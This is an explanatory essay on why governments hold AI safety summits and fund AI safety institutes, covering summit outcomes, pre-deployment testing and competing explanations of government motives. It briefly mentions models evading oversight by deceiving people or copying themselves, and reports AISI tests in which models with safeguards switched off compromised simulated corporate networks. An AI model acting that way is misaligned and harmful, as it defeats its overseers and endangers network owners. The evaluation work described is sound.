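# Why Governments Host AI Safety Summits and Set Up AI Safety Institutes

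## The summits and the institutes since 2023

Since November 2023, governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), and hosts have come forward for two more. In that time, about a dozen governments have set up public bodies, usually called AI safety institutes, to test the most advanced AI models. The British government launched the first institute at the first summit, and other governments announced their own at later summits.

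The Group of Seven, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI already ran programmes on AI. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies recounts that British officials argued these forums either dealt with other aspects of AI or consisted of rich countries. The officials wanted a meeting on a narrower subject, which they called "frontier AI", with a wider range of participants.

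Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by the governments at the first summit, also includes narrower systems with dangerous abilities. It defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the best of the day, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one by 2026.

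Frontier risk is severe harm from such models. The Bletchley signatories identified two sources, deliberate misuse and models slipping out of human control, and were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Six months later in Seoul, ministers gave more concrete examples. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, these included a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. The term excludes everyday harms from AI such as biased decisions, lost jobs and breaches of privacy, although the Bletchley signatories acknowledged several harms of this kind.

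### The summits in order

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its main outcome was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the first day (UK government, 2023). The United States and China both took part in the summit. On the second day, a smaller group met to discuss testing models. It consisted of ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, does not list China as a participant.

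South Korea and Britain together hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, mostly by video link. The main outcome was a set of voluntary promises by companies, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, including Amazon, Microsoft, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu.ai. Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models and at what point it would consider a risk intolerable.

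The third meeting, the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with France as host and India as co-chair. It produced a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), covers only civil uses of AI, as the earlier summits had. Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union signed it. Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and Britain refused. Britain had started the summit series fifteen months earlier.

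India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The word in the summit's official title had by then changed from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". By the close, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The number later passed 90. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reported that this time the United States and Britain endorsed the text, and so did China. The declaration sets out voluntary principles under seven headings, among them wider access to AI resources, economic growth and trusted systems.

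Switzerland will host the next summit, the Geneva AI Summit, on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition centre, back to back with a United Nations event on practical uses of AI. NDTV (2026) lists the summit's two priorities as AI for prosperity and progress, and AI that is trustworthy, responsible and safe. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

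### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises government, usually without any power to compel companies. The British institute grew out of a taskforce announced in April 2023. The United States announced its own in the same month as the Bletchley summit, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three are technical government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy in general, and that none of them regulates. They also help to write standards and work with their counterparts abroad, but their main work is testing.

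An institute needs access to a model to test it. Testing is most useful before the developer releases the model, when faults can still be fixed without customers noticing. When an outside body tests a model at this stage, it is called pre-deployment testing. The British institute (AISI, founded as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) relies on voluntary access, which means that companies let the government test their models although no law requires them to.

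Companies usually agree, but they can decline. Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI early access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), reports emerged later that month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AISI regained access after 17 days, and that only legislation could make this access a right.

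Once evaluators have access to the model, they decide what they want to find out and choose tasks that would show it. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, summarises guidance that the institutes agreed among themselves. The guidance puts this step first and also covers "elicitation", the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. A model may fail a task only because it had poor instructions or too few tools, and a tester who stops there will wrongly report that it lacks a dangerous ability. The French institute recommends that evaluators with little time start with light tests and test further only where those find something.

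In late 2026, AISI tested AI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which it had built with an American security firm. AISI protected the network much as a careful business would and didn't plant any weakness for an attacker to find. It gave each model a computer connected to the network but no passwords, and asked it to recover the encoded administrator password for the research department's systems. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every one, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

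AISI attached many caveats. It had switched off the models' safeguards, so the test measured what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. No human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The findings then go to those who can act on them, including the developer and the institute's own government. Only the developer can change the model or hold it back; an institute without regulatory powers can point out a weakness but cannot forbid a release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through this process. The British prime minister saw the Zero Energy results before the public did, according to a Turkish account, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI told the press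 that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the version on sale had stricter protections. AISI published its findings two weeks after the model went on sale.

The last step is selective publication. The Canadian institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method but withhold certain details, such as test questions on biological weapons or cyberattacks and the techniques that got past a model's safeguards. Malicious readers could use this material. Published test questions can also end up in the data developers use to train their next models, and a model that has already seen the answers can't be reliably tested with those questions.

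### Institutes and regulators

The EU AI Office often appears in lists of AI safety institutes, and it does some of the same work, including evaluating general-purpose models. But it is a regulator that enforces the EU AI Act, a binding law covering the whole European market for AI, so companies answer to it as an authority rather than cooperating voluntarily. In *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024), the think tank CFG argued that the office is not really an institute, because the European Commission gave it that role after the fact, when governments announced an international network and the EU needed a representative.

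CFG also thought that combining the two jobs might make companies slower to trust an institute, since the tester could also enforce the law against them. An institute that relies on voluntary access has to make companies want to cooperate, and some developers told CFG that they had worked with the British institute because it did the best work. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for access to models among ten gaps in British policy.

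The table gives the bodies on which CFG had details in 2024, with the parent body each had then.

| Jurisdiction | Body | Founded | Parent body in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute, now AI Security Institute (AISI) | 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| United States | US AI Safety Institute, from 2025 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology |
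| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | 2022; became the country's safety institute in 2024 | Infocomm Media Development Authority |
| France | AI Evaluation Center | 2024 | Inria (computer science research) and LNE (measurement and testing) |
| European Union (a regulator) | EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission, DG Connect |

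France now takes part in international work through a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. The American body may have changed its name again, since the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Canada, Australia, South Korea and Kenya also belong to the international network of institutes.

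### The international network

At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The same ten countries and the EU had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley. The network grew out of the Seoul statement and began in November 2024 with its first meeting in San Francisco. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. All of them except Kenya signed the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy also signed it but are not members.

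China is not a member. A Chinese AI Safety Network exists, but Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that it had little government involvement and had published little about its work.

The network has no authority over companies or over its own members. The heads of the institutes committed to sharing research on the risks of advanced AI and working together on testing, among other priorities, in their founding mission statement, the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By the time the members met again in Seoul in July 2026, they had finished their first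 joint guidance on how to run a test.

### The question in dispute

None of this settles why governments host the summits and set up the institutes. The summit declarations are not binding, and most of the institutes cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release. An early survey by Araujo and colleagues excluded the reasons for the institutes' emergence from its scope, and another by CFG listed the reasons behind the institutes' goals as an unanswered question.

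The answers others have offered fall into five readings, each explaining a government's action by a particular motive. A government may well have had more than one motive.

- On the frontier-risk reading, governments feared severe harm from the most capable models and wanted the means to understand and reduce it.
- On the industrial-policy reading, they wanted to attract AI companies, investment and skilled people, and to build an AI industry at home.
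- On the capture reading, the established AI companies steered public policy towards their own interests, which is what political scientists call regulatory capture.
- On the prestige reading, host countries and their leaders wanted the standing that comes from convening the world on an important subject.
- On the geopolitical reading, states were competing with one another for influence over the rules of AI and for access to the models themselves.

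## How to tell one government motive from another

A motive here means an outcome that the people behind a decision wanted and expected from it, and without which they would have been less likely to make it. If a prime minister enjoyed the publicity from a summit but would have held it anyway, the publicity was not a motive.

The reasons a government gives in public are weak evidence of its motives, partly because politicians tend to give several at once. Rishi Sunak (2023) announced the British institute in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, a week before the Bletchley summit. He argued that only governments can properly assess risks to national security, that sharing the institute's work suited Britain's historic role in the world, and that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment. Supporters of the frontier-risk, prestige and industrial-policy readings can all cite this speech.

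Neither a body's function (the work it does) nor its effects (the results of that work, including who gains) can establish the government's motive. When AISI reports a vulnerability in a model, the developer gets expert security work at the taxpayer's expense and can sell a safer product. But a minister who cared only about preventing cyberattacks would have ordered the same tests, since nobody can make a company's model safer without also benefiting the company. To show that the government meant to benefit the company, a critic would need evidence that a concern for safety alone would not explain, such as an official holding back a bad result until after a launch.

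Critics often infer a government's motive from whom it listened to. The University of Oxford (2023) published academics' reactions to Sunak's speech. One complained that researchers, many of them women, had warned about AI for years, and that Sunak took an interest only when powerful men with ties to big technology companies did. That may be right about whom he listened to, and it is a good reason to look harder at what the companies gained. But people with a stake in a claim can still persuade a prime minister that it is true, and he may then act because he believes it rather than to benefit them.

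### Whose motive?

"Britain wanted" is shorthand that leaves out how a government reaches its decisions. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) observed that most analysts explain a foreign-policy decision by finding a goal that would make it a reasonable choice for the nation. They assume, for example, that the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba because doing so served some Soviet aim. Allison called this the rational policy model and proposed two others to supplement it. In the organisational process model, what looks like a national choice is the output of large organisations following their usual routines. In the bureaucratic politics model, it is the result of bargaining among officials with different aims and unequal power.

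Allison illustrated the difference with chess. Someone who sees only the moves on a screen will assume that one player is trying to win. But the pieces might belong to several organisations, each moving its own by a fixed procedure, or to several players who bargain over every move. A rook's move that loses a knight for nothing looks like a blunder by a single player, but it makes sense if whoever controls the rook gained a more important position from it.

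Bernstein contended in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of Allison's work neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the first edition's conceptual problems. Allison's warning is still useful here, because all five readings take the form of his rational policy model. A prime minister may want a legacy while the science department wants investment and the testers want to test. An institute staffed by testers will probably go on testing after the minister who founded it leaves office, so continued testing need not mean that the next minister shares the founder's worries.

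Another American political scientist, John Kingdon, was more interested in timing. He argued that problems, policy proposals and political events develop largely separately, and that government acts when someone joins them during a brief opening. The British case fits this fairly well. By mid-2023 ministers could name a problem, since hundreds of AI experts had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The government already had a policy in the form of a taskforce, in which it had invested £100 million by October. The political opening came in June, when Sunak visited Washington and, as BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported, sought President Biden's backing to host a summit. A motive may therefore explain why Sunak wanted a summit without explaining why it happened in 2023.

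### Bootleggers and Baptists

Several groups can also want the same policy for unrelated reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle described in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how he came to this idea while reviewing proposed regulations for the American government in the 1970s. He had expected industry to oppose costly rules, but some industry representatives were afraid he would get the rules removed, because the rules protected their companies from competition.

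His example was the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support it because they object to drinking on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. Lee points out in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to get the law passed, so they needed the Baptists' moral case. The bootleggers profit from the law even if legislators vote for it out of piety.

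AI testing can therefore have both sincere and self-interested supporters, and a company's gain from testing doesn't make the sincere ones frauds. The two groups are easier to tell apart when they want different things. Baptists, for example, also want the police to arrest bootleggers. Similarly, a researcher who fears a dangerous model and an established company that wants a government's endorsement can both support an institute until a test result would delay the company's product.

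The moral arguments that win support for a policy can also change while the interests behind the policy stay the same. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper, found that the successful moral, or "Baptist", arguments varied greatly from one American administration to the next. New official language is therefore poor evidence of a new motive unless the funding or the work changes too.

### What each reading predicts

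Better evidence comes from a costly signal, an action that a government would be unlikely to take for any reason other than the stated motive. The £100 million for the taskforce was a substantial sum, but a prime minister could have spent it solely because he believed that a reputation for safe AI would attract investment. A law forcing companies to hand over their models would be stronger evidence, since it might drive away the companies that an industrial policy is meant to attract. Sunak declined to rush into regulation, arguing that nobody can write sensible laws for something they don't yet understand. A government that feared frontier risk might sincerely believe this, but the argument would also suit a government that wanted to please companies.

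The table shows what to expect if a single motive fully explained a government's actions. These expectations are inferences from the definitions, and real governments will usually partly match more than one row.

| Reading | Who is invited | Powers granted | What gets money | What survives a change of government | When testing conflicts with company or state interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-risk | Every state and company that can build frontier models, rivals included | Access before release, by law if companies refuse | Testers, computing power, safety research | The testing and its budget, under whatever name | Testing continues, and officials act on bad results |
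| Industrial-policy | Investors, start-ups and companies that might open offices | Few, so as not to deter investment | Computing power, skills, help for firms adopting AI | Whatever brings in companies | Testing gives way if an investment is at risk |
| Capture | Established companies, with few critics or small competitors | Voluntary terms for established companies, or rules that newcomers struggle to meet | Work that the companies would otherwise pay for | Arrangements that the companies like | The company gets its way |
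| Prestige | Heads of government, famous executives and as many countries as possible | Few, since a declaration is enough | The event and anything that counts as a world first | Little that a predecessor can take credit for | Officials avoid a public quarrel |
| Geopolitical | Allies, with rivals kept out or at a distance | Control over who may see or buy models | Security testing and national capability | Anything useful against a rival | National advantage comes before both companies and foreign testers |

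Some columns separate the readings better than others. Weak powers over companies fit the industrial-policy, capture and prestige readings about equally well. The last column is more useful because it covers conflicts in which somebody has to lose, but it takes the longest to fill in because such conflicts are rare and governments often settle them in private. A government may also found an institute only because other governments have done so, in which case the institute's design is weak evidence for any of the five motives.

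Analysts should write down what each motive predicts before looking at the evidence. Otherwise, a supporter of the geopolitical reading can explain China's absence from a summit as the host shutting out a rival, and its attendance as the host wanting to keep an eye on one. If a reading can explain both outcomes, neither is evidence for it.

### Britain's invitation to China

China's invitation to Bletchley is a good case because the arguments on both sides were public and the decision could have gone the other way. According to the investment firm behind Air Street Press, Britain at first suggested that only "like-minded" governments would attend, then appeared to back away from this. The governing Conservative Party was divided. *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak* (Devlin, 2023) reported in June 2023 that senior Conservatives wanted China there so that new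 rules would have global support.

James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, announced the invitation. HuffPost UK quoted his reason, that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI while excluding one of the leading nations in the technology. The science department gave Parliament almost the same sentence in a written answer on 17 October, reproduced in UK Parliament's *China* (2023). The two statements count as one piece of evidence because the departments were repeating an agreed line. The science department added that frontier risks, including biological and cyber attacks, are international by nature.

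Independent researchers had already made a fuller version of this case. Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, reported on an expert workshop held without government involvement. Several participants argued that the OECD and the Group of Seven would exclude China by default, that export controls on chips would probably only delay its ability to build dangerous models, and that China would be more willing to adopt rules it had helped write. But inviting China might also reduce other states' enthusiasm for the summit, increase disagreement, and make delegates speak less freely. One participant opposed the invitation.

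Others thought Britain was thinking of its own standing when it invited China. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) linked the invitation to Sunak's wish to lead on global AI governance. It added that several Group of Seven leaders would apparently miss the summit, so China's presence would make the event more significant. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, in the trade publication Telecoms.com, remarked that the invitation gave Sunak a chance to play the mature statesman.

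The strongest British objections came from Sunak's own party, during a row over alleged Chinese spying in Parliament. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to ask him to withdraw China's invitation. In the letter, quoted in HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, she argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and that no reasonable person would expect it to keep to anything agreed at the summit. She also pointed to Britain's 2020 decision to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said that engaging with China made Britain look weak.

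Many American critics doubted that cooperation with China could work at all. Cain (2023) told the US Senate in June that an appeal by OpenAI's chief executive for China to help shape safety guidelines was "mind-boggling", given the Communist Party's use of AI for surveillance. He was not discussing Britain's invitation to China, but the same objection applies. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that American diplomats find that China puts its contest with the United States ahead of common interests. He also suggested that safety talks could buy Beijing time to develop its own AI. But in the same article, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University said that China's inclusion was very important.

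An article published by CNAS described considerable pushback against China's invitation from the United States, the EU and Japan, and within Britain. That makes the invitation look politically difficult, but perhaps less so than the headlines suggested. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit, described the invitation as "a very big call" and presumed that Sunak had secured American consent. The American commerce secretary then shared a stage with China's vice-minister of science and technology.

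Chinese officials attended both days of the summit, but the South China Morning Post reported that they were not invited to one meeting on safety and security risks. In his closing remarks, published as *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) described the agreement on testing models before release as one between companies and "like-minded governments". He also said that those who had opposed inviting China, or had doubted that it would sign anything, were wrong. China's signature shows that the doubters misjudged Beijing, but it resulted from the invitation and is not evidence of why Sunak sent it.

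A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an action favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the action if the first explanation were the whole truth, divided by its probability if the second were. A ratio of 1 means the action favours neither. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic. The second column of figures assumes that Britain has already invited China.

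| Reading, taken as the whole truth | Invented probability that Britain invites China | Invented probability that Britain then leaves China out of the testing agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-risk | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Prestige | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pure rivalry | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The invitation is 0.7 ÷ 0.1 = 7 times as likely if the motive is frontier risk as it is if the motive is pure rivalry. On the invitation alone, someone who thought these two motives equally likely beforehand, and considered no others, should now hold odds of 7 to 1, or about 88%, in favour of frontier risk. The invitation is also 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6 times as likely under prestige as under rivalry. But it is only 0.7 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.2, times as likely under frontier risk as under prestige, which would raise the probability of frontier risk from 50% to 54%.

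China's absence from the testing agreement, however, favors rivalry over frontier risk as the motive. The ratio of frontier risk to rivalry for this evidence is 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67, and multiplying it by 7 lowers the combined ratio to about 4.7. The comparison with prestige does not change.

Different guesses would give different numbers. A reader who thinks a rival might well invite China in order to watch it could raise the 0.1 to 0.3, which would lower the first ratio from 7 to 2.3. The invitation would still count against rivalry as the whole explanation, but not against rivalry as one motive among several. A government that feared both AI and China might, as Britain did, ask China to sign the declaration but not to join the testing.

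Under any plausible assumptions, inviting China does little to distinguish concern about frontier risk from a desire for prestige, because either motive gave a prime minister good reason to want China to attend. Actions that few people would notice, such as long-term funding for tests whose results the government keeps secret, would distinguish the two motives better.

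## Concern about the risks of frontier AI

The frontier-risk explanation is that governments acted largely for the reasons ministers gave. On this account, national leaders came to believe that advanced AI models could cause severe harm, thought the state could not judge the danger for itself, and built the means to judge it. Britain is the best test of this explanation because it moved first and has spent the most.

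A government could accept some of these premises without the rest. Ministers who were certain that a model was dangerous could restrict it without testing it, while ministers with no fear of AI might still hire experts, for example to help hospitals use it. This explanation therefore applies to leaders who thought a catastrophe was possible but did not know how likely it was, even if none of them expected human extinction.

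### How the worry reached Downing Street

British politicians had heard warnings about AI for years and done little about them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this history for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that has run a conference with AISI and admires its work. In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", but also proposed that Britain hold a global summit on AI ethics by the end of 2019. British politicians therefore wanted a global summit on AI before many of them feared the technology, which counts against the view that concern about frontier risks led governments to host summits.

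In March 2023, Sunak's government was still thinking mainly about growth. In a policy white paper, it argued that it was too early for rules aimed at foundation models, the general-purpose models trained on very large amounts of data that are behind products like ChatGPT. The following month, ministers committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce to build Britain's own capabilities and spread the use of safe and reliable models.

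In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any model larger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Elon Musk, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and the technology investor Ian Hogarth signed it. The Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter in the House of Commons and argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the risks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

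Six days earlier, those three company heads had met Sunak in Downing Street. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement issued the same day, they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". Ritchie and colleagues add that the company heads argued Britain could lead an international summit. Three years later, in a New York Times interview republished by The Indian Express, Sunak said of the meeting, "The pace of development was surprising even to them." By then he had an institute to defend, so the joint statement is better evidence. But it does not record what Sunak thought of the discussion, and the companies had commercial interests in the subject.

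The government changed course within a month. Sunak announced the summit in June, saying he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation, and put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, with the kind of freedom that an earlier taskforce had used to buy Covid vaccines. Safety research ahead of the summit became a main part of his job. He had already written publicly against a rush towards AI that matches human abilities.

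Ministers had committed the £100 million before the May meeting, so the sum is poor evidence that the meeting frightened them. The change of purpose is better evidence, because they had set the money aside to build up British AI and spread its use but then spent it on people who would look for AI's dangers.

Sunak set out all three premises on 26 October 2023, in the speech announcing the institute. That day the government took what he called the "highly unusual step" of publishing its own analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of it. He said that only the companies were testing their models, and that even they did not always understand what the models might become able to do. He argued that the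 state should not leave them "marking their own homework", a phrase Hogarth had used in a report seven weeks earlier.

In the same speech, Sunak told people not to lose sleep over losing control of AI and admitted that some experts think it will never happen. He still wanted to act, because the consequences would be serious and AI developers themselves were warning about it. This combination was confusing. Ciaran Martin, the former cybersecurity chief, wrote for the Blavatnik School of Government that this was the one area where Sunak's messaging "faltered slightly".

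A week later, in a joint Declaration published by the UK government, the governments at Bletchley said the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They attributed this partly to capabilities that are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict", and agreed to develop the public sector's ability to study them. But the Declaration is weak evidence of how strongly any one signatory held these views, because 28 countries and the EU all had to accept the wording. The signatories also asked one another to consider the importance of "pro-innovation" regulation, and they did not use the word "extinction".

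The delegates disagreed about how serious the risks were. Martin sorted them into "doomers", who feared human extinction; optimists, such as Meta's representatives; and a group he called securo-pragmatists, including himself, who saw a set of separate, manageable security problems. According to CSIS, the delegates' official readout described current systems as "relatively easily controlled" and not an existential risk. The delegates worried mostly about models that nobody had built yet.

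### Money and staff

When Hogarth started work in June 2023, the science department employed about 1,500 civil servants and one specialist in frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Rajkumar had paused his PhD to join and had three years' experience in the field, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), Hogarth's first progress report. With one specialist, the department could not have checked a company's claims about its model. Within 11 weeks, Hogarth counted over 50 years of combined experience in his research team. His second progress report, also titled *Frontier AI Taskforce*, put the figure at 150 years. The team's experience did grow, but years of experience don't show how much testing a team has done.

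Persuading leading researchers to join the government was the hardest part, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. Companies paid far more and had more prestige. A Bloomberg columnist wrote in Mint that AISI now has more than 100 technical staff. Apart from senior leaders, they can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake to take the job. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $900 billion.

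The staff made these sacrifices, which are therefore good evidence that the researchers believe in the risk but much weaker evidence about the ministers who hired them at below-market salaries. Sunak did give up something himself when he let Ollie Ilott, who ran his domestic private office, leave Downing Street to direct the taskforce, whose advisory board included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Few voters know or care who runs a prime minister's private office, so Ilott's move brought Sunak no publicity. The move is a small piece of evidence, but the frontier-risk reading explains it better than the prestige reading does.

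AISI's budget is large for a safety institute, though small by the standards of government spending. It received £240 million in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, according to the Bloomberg column. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at roughly an eighth of the British figure. But in the speech announcing the institute, Sunak also promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer, nine or ten times what the taskforce had received.

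AISI's budget is too small to show that anyone in government expected a catastrophe, because a minister who thought the danger real but improbable could quite easily justify spending that much. Suppose, using invented figures, that ministers thought there was a 1 in 100 chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that would cost the country £100 billion. The expected loss would be £1 billion a year, and an institute costing £66 million would be worth having if it cut that loss by 6.6%. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the institute would have to cut the loss by 66%.

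### Three prime ministers

An institute founded for one prime minister's glory would give the next one little reason to pay for it. Sunak lost the election of July 2024 to Labour's Keir Starmer, who kept AISI and gave it more money. When Starmer's government renamed it in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted that its work "won't change", as DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* records. (DSIT is the science department.)

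Five months later AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million for research into making AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic organisations supported it. DSIT warned in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* that today's methods for controlling AI would probably be insufficient for more capable systems. Sunak had ranked losing control of AI as the least likely risk, and a government of a different party was now paying for research on it. The fund is stronger evidence of concern than its size suggests, because research of this kind wins few votes and gives ministers nothing to open in public.

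Andy Burnham's concern about AI risks is harder to judge. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him when he became prime minister in July 2026. In September, an opposition leader asked him in Parliament about reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also be a source of solutions, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

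In October the British government announced an extra £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists a further £165 million for research and defences against biological threats, in a package that also paid for chip design and skills.

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was at a "tipping point". AISI had written to him that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was not certain of this. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he set up a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

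One commentator quoted in The Week said it took AISI's letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. Burnham said that AI tools had helped the attackers, though investigators had not finished their work. But the government had announced the extra funding a month before he became this concerned, so officials and other ministers must already have been worried, or at least under pressure. That summer and autumn, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in several security incidents during testing.

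A less flattering explanation for Burnham's warning comes from a Politico journalist, also quoted by The Week, who wrote that Downing Street felt it had to "show that it has a grip" on the issue. A prime minister may worry more about being blamed for a disaster than about the disaster itself. None of the five readings fully covers this motive, although it would only influence a prime minister who thinks a disaster could happen.

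### What AISI found and published

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public, fearing that the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks worldwide. The AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for testing. Six days later it published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which describes two kinds of test.

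In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI gave each model five runs at its harder exercises, with a limit of 50 million tokens (fragments of text that the model reads or writes) per run. On expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to chain many together. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each and took over the whole network in three of them, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best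 model, Claude Opus 4.6.

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Mythos Preview failed to complete another simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates the systems that control industrial machinery. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure shows little about whether it could have attacked the machinery.

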